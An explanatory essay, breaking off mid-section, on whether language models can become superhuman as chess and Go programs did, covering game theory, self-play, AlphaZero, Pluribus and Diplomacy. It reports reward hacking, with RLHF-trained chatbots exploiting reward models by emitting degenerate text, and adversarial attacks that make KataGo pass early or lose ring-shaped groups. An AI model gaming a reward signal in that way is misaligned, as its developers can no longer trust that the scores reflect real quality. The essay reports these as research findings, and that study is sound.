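# Can AI Be Superhuman at Open-Ended Language Tasks as It Is at Chess?

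## What is being asked, and why do chess and language look so different?

Computer programs play chess, Go and two-player poker better than any human. Several of them learned by playing against themselves, given only the rules of the game. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no obvious equivalent, because a task like explaining photosynthesis has no rules that determine a winner. Researchers disagree about whether these models can still come to write, explain, persuade and joke better than the best humans, as reliably as chess engines beat grandmasters. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the method used for chess carries over to language.

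The rules of chess determine when a game ends and who has won, so spectators will agree about a checkmate. No such rules determine the best possible summary of a newspaper article. One editor may want three sentences that a hurried reader can absorb, while another wants to keep the caveat from the ninth paragraph. A program can play a million chess games overnight and have every result by morning, but if it writes a million summaries, somebody still has to decide which ones are good.

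### Games and payoffs

A *zero-sum game* is one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In two-player poker, every dollar one player wins is a dollar the other loses. Chess also fits the definition once its results are given numbers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess from the rules alone. For AlphaZero, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the two players' scores always add up to zero.

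*Winner-take-all* means that only winning counts, not the margin. People often confuse it with zero-sum, but they are different properties. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, maximised its probability of winning. Poker for money is zero-sum but not winner-take-all, because a big pot is worth more than a small one. An architecture competition can be winner-take-all without being zero-sum. Only one firm gets the commission, but all of them have paid for their drawings, so the gains and losses don't cancel.

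Chess isn't quite winner-take-all either, since draws are common at the top level. AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, ended with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Silver and colleagues mention a long-standing belief that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. AlphaZero therefore optimized the expected result, counting draws. The outcome of a game is still exact, because a draw is as definite a result as a checkmate.

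A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, writes this in the standard form uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. Here s is the whole set of strategies, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and s₋ᵢ is the other player's strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with each option equally likely. No plan wins more often than it loses against an opponent who does that, and the minimax theorem extends this kind of safety to two-player zero-sum games in general.

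In a *general-sum game*, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so the players may share some or all of their interests. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a small example, Deal or No Deal, in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players see the same few books, hats and balls, but each has private point values for them. They discuss who gets what, then each submits a proposal. Under the original rules, both players get zero if the proposals don't fit together.

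Call the value of one player's share X and the other's Y. Liao and colleagues paid the first player X + λY, paid the second the mirror image, and varied λ. Suppose the players strike a deal worth 7 points to one and 5 to the other:

- With λ = 0, the original game, they collect 7 and 5.
- With λ = 1 both collect 12, and they are on the same team.
- With λ = −1 they collect 2 and −2, which makes the game zero-sum. The player facing −2 would do better to wreck the deal and take zero.

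All three versions use the same items and the same English, and differ only in scoring. Liao and colleagues note that communication is not useful between fully rational players in the zero-sum version. If a speaker gains by making the listener believe something, the listener loses. That is some reason to expect chess-like conditions to be rare where people choose to talk, and they write that "most language tasks are partially or fully cooperative". Deal or No Deal also shows that cooperation and vagueness are separate problems, because its scoring is as exact as that of chess even when the players' interests coincide.

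### Learning, and what "superhuman" means

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For example, a program that gets +1 for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing elsewhere will, after enough attempts, take the turns that lead out. In *self-play*, a system trains on games against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. AlphaZero combined the two, starting from random moves.

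A *language model* assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, it uses the tokens (chunks of words) so far to predict the next one, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". This procedure involves no opponent and no score for the finished text, though developers add scores later, in further training.

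*Superhuman* performance means reliably better results than the best human performers on a stated task under stated conditions. Beating the average person, or the average expert, is a weaker achievement and needs a weaker name. In chess the evidence is overwhelming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets the top engine's 2024 rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which turns rating gaps into expected results, against the human peak of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The gap corresponds to an expected score of 98.8% for the engine. (Engines mostly earn their ratings against engines and humans against humans, so the exact figure is rough, but nobody disputes the direction.)

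Sources use "superhuman" differently. The "Levels of AGI" scale by Morris and colleagues, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents it, reserves the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. It places AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower, while the Google DeepMind paper calls both superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman across virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaGo. The question about language is narrower and concerns individual tasks, such as summarising or telling jokes.

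Even the narrow meaning of "superhuman" is hard to apply to general-sum games. Ismail remarks that it is not always clear what the word would mean there, and his main example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to continue and let the pot grow. In the textbook equilibrium, the first player stops immediately. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue, and they earn significantly more by doing so. A program that played the equilibrium perfectly would earn less than the human average. In the fully cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, both players always receive the same score, so a program cannot outscore its partner and only teams can be compared.

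### Four kinds of language task

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, listed three conditions that let an AI system practise a task, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The system can practise if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automated process scores each attempt). Chess easily meets all three conditions, but language tasks fall short of them, and which conditions they fall short of varies by task.

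| Kind of task | Examples | What decides how well it went | Where practice gets hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | A mathematics problem, a program with tests | A verifier: a procedure or model that checks whether the output is correct | Hardly anywhere, given good problems and good tests |
| Contests with a measured outcome | Persuading people to donate or change their vote | A count of money or votes afterwards | Every attempt uses up a person, who can't hear the argument afresh |
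| Cooperative tasks | Explaining fractions to a pupil, negotiating a contract | What both sides achieve together | The partner has to be a person, or a faithful stand-in for one |
| Works judged on quality | A story, a joke, a summary | Readers' verdicts | Readers disagree, and no automated score stands behind them |

An *open-ended language task*, in the strict sense, is one whose output is free text and for which no fixed rule settles which of two outputs is better. This excludes tasks with checkable answers and includes writing judged on quality. Real tasks combine checkable and open-ended parts. A fixed rule can check whether a summary gets the mayor's name right, but not whether it picked the right three facts. A price negotiation ends in a sum of money, but that sum doesn't fully measure success, because a negotiator who squeezes out the last dollar may lose the next contract.

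Works judged on quality look least like chess. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) partly explains why by noting that many different outputs may be valid, and each may satisfy some aspects of a request while failing others, so no single criterion captures success. For example, a summary can be accurate and complete but unreadable. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on storytelling, adds that human evaluation is expensive and that human judges agree poorly. The poor agreement is the bigger problem. Money can buy more judges, but if good editors persistently prefer different summaries, there may be no "best possible summary" until someone specifies the reader and the purpose.

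### "Just barely RL"

Karpathy had drawn a sharper contrast with games in August 2024, in a post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was then the usual last stage in making a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Karpathy complained that this only resembles AlphaGo's training, and illustrated the difference by imagining AlphaGo trained with RLHF.

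Karpathy considered what would happen if developers trained a Go program on human preferences. They would ask people which of two positions they like better, collect perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and train a reward model to imitate this "vibe check". The program would then learn moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly. Karpathy thought it would play poorly, for two reasons. What people like in a position is only a proxy for winning, and it can mislead. The more serious problem is that the program would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the comparison data, that get very high scores. He reported the same failure in chatbots, which after too much of this training may start answering with strings such as "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates them as excellent. Adding those cases to the training data helps only until new ones turn up. Developers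 therefore stop after some hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep maximising its wins until it passed the best human players.

AlphaZero also relied on a neural network to judge positions, so using one as a judge isn't the problem in itself. The network estimated how the game would turn out from each position. Silver and colleagues trained it on the results of finished games, and each new batch of self-play provided new results to correct its estimates. A model of human preferences has no equivalent of a finished game to correct it. More comparisons can make it better at predicting what people like, but what people like is itself a proxy.

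Karpathy saw some value in RLHF because it relies on people comparing answers, which is easier than writing them. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick a good one out of several. But there was no equivalent of winning the game. He asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a failed software installation, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python.

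Training on checkable answers has since become standard, as Karpathy noted in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). This solves much of the problem in the Java example, because a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. There has been little such progress on the joke and the summary. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) still says that open-ended writing has no such verifier, and that models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

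### Two separate claims

Even if self-play can't make language models superhuman as it did chess programs, another method might. Self-play worked in chess because the game has an exact win condition and players with opposed interests, which open-ended language tasks lack. That is a reason to doubt self-play for language, but the claim that superhuman performance in language is out of reach needs separate support.

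AI can outperform the best humans without self-play, and chess is the simplest example. Deep Blue beat Kasparov two decades before AlphaZero, using a huge search and an evaluation of positions that human experts had refined by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds two cases from outside board games. IBM's Watson outscored two of the strongest human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, in ordinary English, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. Neither needed self-play. But every one of these tasks has an exact standard, whether a checkmate, a correct quiz answer or a structure that a laboratory can measure. The cases therefore don't show that AI can do without such a standard, which is harder to replace than self-play when the task is writing stories or jokes.

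The same paper argues more broadly that AI has no "human ceiling". It reports looking for principled arguments that capabilities will stop improving once they match the best humans, and finding none. It calls this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", which seems fair, since the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Still, the result puts some burden of proof on anyone who thinks that language is the exception.

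Even writers who think that self-play won't work for language as it did for chess tend not to conclude that superhuman language ability is out of reach. *Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post, argues that chess suits self-play because it has evident rules and a clear success condition, and that language has neither. An isolated community's language drifts into a dialect, and the post predicts that the language of a model talking to itself would likewise drift away from that of its human readers. But it also suggests that contact with the world could supply the missing success conditions. Karpathy wrote that finding real rewards for open-ended tasks was "not in principle impossible", and that a language model trained on them would have "a real shot of beating humans in open-domain problem solving". Ruling out superhuman language ability requires a further argument, such as that a system which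 learns from human text and human judgments has nothing to make it better than the people who supplied them.

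## Why does self-play produce superhuman play in two-player zero-sum games?

AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it isn't obvious why its skill should carry over to other opponents. A tennis player who only practised against her twin might pick up tricks that work on nobody else. But in two-player zero-sum games, a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 gives a mathematical reason to expect the skill to carry over.

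### The minimax theorem

Suppose each player chooses a strategy, which may be a random mix such as "rock half the time, paper half the time". If you have to announce your mix first, your opponent will pick the reply that hurts you most, so you should choose the mix with the best worst case. If your opponent announces first, you get to pick the best reply. Going second looks like an advantage. The minimax theorem shows that it isn't one, at least in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many options:

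max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

Here u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff when she plays x and her opponent plays y, and the number v is the *value* of the game. The first player has a strategy that earns her at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that limits the first player's average payoff to at most v. Any such pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) notes that the converse also holds in these games, so every equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against any opponent.

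A game that treats both players alike has a value of 0. In chess, White may have an edge, but it cancels out if the players alternate colours. In either case, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose two laboratories compute different equilibria of the same game, and one plays its first-player strategy against the other's second-player strategy. The first player earns at least v and the second concedes at most v, so the result is exactly v and neither can gain by switching. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium a program finds when it trains alone, or which one its future opponents have found.

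### A worked example

In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock pays 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium is to throw rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The table shows your payoff for each combination of throws, and your average payoff if you use this mix.

| Opponent throws | You throw rock (1/4) | You throw paper (1/2) | You throw scissors (1/4) | Your average |
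|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 0 |
| Scissors | +2 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 |

Any reply, or mixture of replies, earns the opponent an average of 0. The bonus for rock makes paper, rather than rock, more common because paper beats the throw that has become more attractive. A player who kept to the ordinary equal mix would lose money to an opponent who always threw rock. That opponent would draw a third of the time, lose 1 a third of the time and win 2 a third of the time, for an average profit of 1/3 per round. This profit is the equal mix's *exploitability*, the most an opponent can gain beyond the value of the game.

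The equilibrium player only breaks even on average here, but Brown and Sandholm note that this is peculiar to such simple games. If we add a fourth throw, water, that loses 1 to each of the others, the equilibrium mix stays the same and never includes water, but it now earns 1 every time the opponent makes the mistake of throwing water. Poker and chess allow many such mistakes, and even very good players make some of them. Equilibrium play can therefore beat people without a model of them or their usual mistakes.

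### From regret to equilibrium

Nobody can write down the equilibrium of full-scale poker as one can for rock-paper-scissors. Programs approximate it by self-play, and a quantity called *regret* measures how close they have come. A player's average regret is how much more per round she would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy, against the play that she actually faced. If xₜ and yₜ are the two players' strategies in round t, the first player's average regret after T rounds is

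(1/T) × max over x′ of Σₜ [u(x′, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)]

For example, if you lost 0.1 per round and the best policy, always throwing paper, would have earned 0.2, your average regret is 0.3.

Regret matching is one simple way to drive regret towards zero. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used it in training a program to superhuman level at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). Each player keeps a running total of regret for each option and chooses each option with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Suppose you begin the modified game with an equal mix and your opponent throws rock. Your mix earns −1/3 on average against rock. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −2, so the regrets are 1/3, 4/3 and −5/3. In the next round you throw paper with probability 4/5 and rock with probability 1/5.

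If both players' average regret is at most some small number ε, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Let w be the first player's average payoff per round, so the second player's is −w. Let A and B be the first and second players' strategies, each averaged over all the rounds.

1. No fixed strategy x′ would have earned the first player more than w + ε per round. Playing x′ against each of the opponent's strategies in turn earns the same on average as playing it against B, so u(x′, B) ≤ w + ε for every x′.
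2. The same reasoning for the second player, with the signs reversed, gives u(A, y′) ≥ w − ε for every y′.
3. Setting y′ = B in step 2 gives u(A, B) ≥ w − ε. By step 1, the first player can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching away from A.
4. Setting x′ = A in step 1 gives u(A, B) ≤ w + ε. By step 2, the second player can also gain at most 2ε by switching away from B.

A and B therefore form a *2ε-equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by being the only one to change strategy. A's exploitability is also at most 2ε, because the value v is at most w + ε and A never earns less than w − ε. The first bound follows from step 1, since some strategy earns at least v against B, and the second follows from step 2. MacQueen and Wright prove a more general result that reduces to the 2ε bound for two players.

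The proof depends on the game being zero-sum, because it treats the two players' payoffs as w and −w. If the second player's payoffs were not the negative of A's, her low regret would not limit how badly A could do against a new opponent. Because they are, the two copies' low regret limits the damage that any opponent can do, including opponents who never took part in training. More training tightens this limit. With regret matching, the number of rounds needed to reduce the error to ε grows at worst in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error takes at most about four times as many rounds.

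### How naive self-play goes in circles

The guarantee applies to average strategies, and a program that only learns to beat its latest version can miss the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always throws rock, the second learns to throw paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The fourth version is identical to the first even though each version beats its predecessor every time, so a perfect record against previous versions doesn't show that the program has improved.

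Mixing the three versions equally doesn't fix this in the modified game, because an equal mix loses 1/3 per round to a player who always throws rock. Regret matching avoids this problem by tracking how much each option would have earned over the whole history of play.

How much cycling matters in practice depends on the game. In poker, the value of a bluff depends on how often a player bluffs, so a program has to get the proportions right. In chess, a good move is good regardless of how often a player chooses it, as Facebook AI (2019) wrote in a post on its poker research. Cycles may also become rarer as players improve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite earlier work arguing that games like Go become more *transitive* with skill. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Their own experimental results fit poorly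 with that view.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero continually trains one neural network, with parameters θ, on games that the current network plays against itself. It doesn't compute regrets or average its past versions. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the game's result, between −1 and +1. This v is an estimate for one position, not the value of the whole game. Silver and colleagues describe the training as a cycle with four steps.

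1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates as likely and promising, and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often the simulations chose each move.
2. **Self-play game.** The program picks moves for both sides from π, with some added noise so that it keeps trying new things, and continues until the game ends.
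3. **Result.** The rules turn the final position into a score z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts θ to reduce the error (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖² over the positions from these games.

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts. If the network gives a position 0.8 and the player goes on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. With a forecast of −0.5, the penalty would be only 0.25. The term −π·log p pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

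The cycle improves play because 800 simulations usually find a better move than the network's first guess. The network then learns to predict the move the search would choose, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. Search alone could also amplify the network's errors, but the results of finished games keep correcting the forecasts that guide the search.

AlphaZero trained for chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. About 5,000 specialised processors generated the games, and 64 trained the network. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. Without being shown any human games, it found and often played each of the twelve most popular human openings. With the same algorithm, it won 90 of 100 games of shogi, or Japanese chess, against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for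 three days, by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. If one algorithm works for three such different games, the reason should be something they have in common.

They share at least four things that help a learner:

- **An exact and cheap verdict.** No amount of training changes what counts as checkmate.
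- **Unlimited games.** A new game costs only computing time.
- **An opponent of matched strength.** A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can hardly tell which of her moves were any good. A copy of the program is always about as strong as the program itself.
- **Room above human play.** In noughts and crosses a careful child can already draw against a perfect player, so nothing can be superhuman at it. The best human chess and Go players turned out to be far from perfect.

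How strong a program becomes through self-play also depends on its design and computing power. Silver and colleagues list earlier chess programs that learned this way, including Meep, which started from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, and Giraffe, which reached about the level of an international master. These programs had the same rules, automatic scoring and evenly matched opponents as AlphaZero. AlphaZero surpassed them with a deep network, a search suited to it and a great deal of computing power.

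### Superhuman without the guarantee: Pluribus

Six-player poker is a good test of whether self-play works only because it approximates an unbeatable equilibrium. The game is still zero-sum, since every dollar one player wins is lost by another, but with more than two players an equilibrium strategy can lose. The method that finds equilibria in two-player poker also may not converge to one in the six-player game. If the equilibrium guarantee were the whole explanation, self-play should stop working here.

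Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play the no-limit Texas hold'em version of this game. They aimed to beat elite professionals in practice rather than to find an equilibrium. Pluribus starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It can do this because the other players are copies of itself, so it can compute how they would have responded. It adds the differences to a running total of regret for each action, then plays high-regret actions more often. This method is called *counterfactual regret minimisation*, and it tracks regret separately at every decision point.

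Poker has too many decision points to treat individually, so Pluribus considers between one and 14 bet sizes at a time and groups similar hands. The result is a coarse strategy for the whole game, which the program refines by searching ahead during play. Because opponents may change their approach later in the hand, the search lets each player choose among four ways of continuing: the coarse strategy, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't give its cards away. Computing the coarse strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

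In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, always against five professionals from a pool of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or about $5 when the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, is $100. The researchers consider this a very high win rate against such opponents. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand.

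These results make it likely that Pluribus was better than the professionals as a group, but the margin is much narrower than in chess. The standard error on the 48 was 25, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck, so a rough 95% range runs from just below zero to about 97. Facebook AI reported a further match against Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from breaking even. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* adds that Pluribus's win rate was lower than those of Libratus and DeepStack, two programs for two-player poker. The evidence that Pluribus could reliably beat the best humans is therefore good but not overwhelming.

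Pluribus shows that play at this level doesn't require the two-player guarantee, but not that self-play works in every game with several players. Facebook AI pointed out that poker players have little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail at some very simple coordination games. Based on experiments with Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, MacQueen and Wright suggest that this kind of self-play ends up in a region of multiplayer poker that closely resembles a set of separate two-player zero-sum games, one between each pair of players. If that also holds for full-scale poker, Pluribus succeeded without the guarantee partly because the game it played was close to the kind the guarantee covers.

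### Superhuman without being unbeatable: attacks on Go programs

Go raises the opposite problem. It is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists. Programs trained like AlphaZero are far stronger than any human, but that doesn't show they are close to the unbeatable strategy. Wang and colleagues tested this by training programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

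Their attacker, or *adversary*, learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and could query KataGo's network for its likely move in any position. The adversary's network started from random settings and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. Self-play provides such a series of opponents automatically.

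The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a fixed rule about passing to block this strategy and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

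The ring attack used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. A visit is one simulated line of play in the search. Even with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won once after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a strong player certain to win.

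KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost never won, until Wang and colleagues trained it further and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each one (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

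| Defence | How it works | Win rates of new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions | KataGo's developer adds known attacks to the starting positions for self-play | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Repeated attack and defence | The defender trains against an adversary, a new adversary trains against the defender, and so on for nine rounds | Final-round adversary: 42% at 65,536 visits. Separate adversary: 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
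| A different kind of network | A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, replaces a design that works outward from small neighbourhoods | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence made attacks harder, and the program that had been through nine rounds was hard for a new attacker to beat when it searched deeply, but attackers still beat every defence. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, which people easily learn to defend against. In 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way. It also mentioned that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that teachers show to novices.

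Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play partly causes the weakness. Training corrects the network's forecasts on positions that come up in its games, but nothing leads a copy with the same blind spot to steer the game towards it. They reach this view mainly by elimination, since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. They didn't train a comparable Go program by another method, so the cause could also be deep learning in general. Still, Brown and Sandholm had noticed something similar in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, where programs beat top players, but people with more experience of them then learned how to win. Brown and Sandholm suggested that the cause might be the training methods, which weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

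Pluribus may have such weaknesses too. Brown and Sandholm took its steady results over 12 days as a sign that the professionals had found nothing to exploit. But Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found the ring attack before their program did.

### Which features do the work?

These programs are superhuman because they are much stronger than people at ordinary play, even though they can still be beaten. KataGo reliably beats opponents who try to play well, but it can lose to someone who deliberately plays strangely. A claim of superhuman performance should therefore specify what opponents may know and how long they have had to prepare.

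The verdict looks like the hardest feature to do without, because every one of these programs learned from results determined by the rules. Those results can involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but Pluribus could still learn because luck averages out over enough of them. A biased verdict is much worse, as in Karpathy's imagined AlphaGo trained on human preferences. Even a perfect verdict corrects only the mistakes that come up during training, and KataGo's misjudgment of rings had rarely been exposed in its training games.

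A program can start from random moves and keep improving because self-play makes it easy to generate many practice games against an opponent of matching strength. Researchers can arrange a suitable series of opponents by hand, as they did for the adversary in Go, but self-play provides one automatically and needs no stronger teacher. This lets a program keep improving past the best humans, provided that the game has room for better play.

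In a two-player zero-sum game, a strong copy of the program is a reasonable substitute for a stranger because both try to win by exploiting its mistakes. Learning to withstand the copy is therefore useful preparation for other opponents. The minimax theorem makes this a guarantee for programs that get close to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, including one in which two language models compete to write the answer that a judge prefers. Pluribus is evidence that the benefit can extend to six-player poker, though its opponents still wanted its money and could hardly communicate with it. Explaining fractions to a pupil is different because she is not trying to make the teacher fail, and what helps her depends on what she already knows.

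## What goes wrong when players must cooperate or there are more than two?

A teacher and her pupil succeed or fail together, so a lot depends on how each interprets what the other does. Self-play can produce a program that interprets its own copies perfectly but hardly anyone else. A simple game that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in *Convention* (1969) shows how this can happen.

### Six perfect codes

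In a *signalling game*, a sender looks into a box that holds an apple, a banana or a cherry, and flashes a red, green or blue light. The receiver sees only the light and has to name the fruit. Both players get 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A perfect code gives each fruit its own light, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes. Each is a Nash equilibrium, since the players already get every answer right.

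Suppose two laboratories each train a sender and a receiver together, and training is equally likely to end in any of the six codes. Both pairs get every answer right. If one laboratory's sender then plays with the other's receiver, there are three possibilities:

- The codes are identical (probability 1/6), and the receiver is always right.
- The codes agree about one fruit and swap the other two (probability 3/6), and the receiver is right a third of the time.
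- The codes agree about nothing (probability 2/6), and the receiver is always wrong.

If each fruit is equally common, the receiver is right 1/6 × 1 + 3/6 × 1/3 + 2/6 × 0 = 1/3 of the time on average. She could do as well by ignoring the lights and guessing. More training wouldn't help, since both pairs were already perfect. The laboratories have to find the same equilibrium here, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it wouldn't have mattered which ones they found.

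*Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), a review of research on such games, describes a working code as a *convention*, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner uses it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard conventions as "up to us" rather than determined by human nature or the rest of the world. Nobody has to agree on a convention in advance. The review cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who showed that signalling systems can emerge through simple evolutionary dynamics. But those dynamics don't favour one perfect code over another when the signals are interchangeable.

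Human languages have the same problem, with many more words. "Dog" and "Hund" are equally good names for a dog, but each works only among people who already use it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a program which learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not learn to speak English, even with unlimited computing power.

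### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The clearest experiment on this problem used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and win by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone moves at the same time, and one player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore need temporary allies, although only one player can win outright. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

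DORA, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained with regret matching, learned by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as often as they liked before the 26 official games. (Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman without being unbeatable. A program that trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.)

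The researchers used the same method for the seven-player game. They tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and against a variant of DORA that started from human games. In each test, one copy of one program played six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 1/7, or 14.3%.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's average score |
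|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Variant that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Variant that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Variant that started from human games | 2.2% |

A lone SearchBot almost always loses among six DORAs, so DORA isn't simply weaker than SearchBot. The two DORAs are even better evidence that weakness isn't the explanation, since they differ only in the random numbers used in training and each still does badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that different training runs probably reach different, incompatible equilibria. For example, two allies may both expect to attack with the other's support, so both attacks fail. Six identical programs do have an advantage in coordinating against an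 outsider, but the variant that started from human games still scored 36.3% among six SearchBots.

Seven-player no-press Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, because the players' shares of the score always add up to 100%. When a game ends in a draw, each player's share is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres get 66%, 23% and 11%. But being zero-sum is not enough to make self-play reliable. With more than two players, some can gain at the expense of the rest by working together, and that requires conventions.

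### When self-play keeps its guarantee

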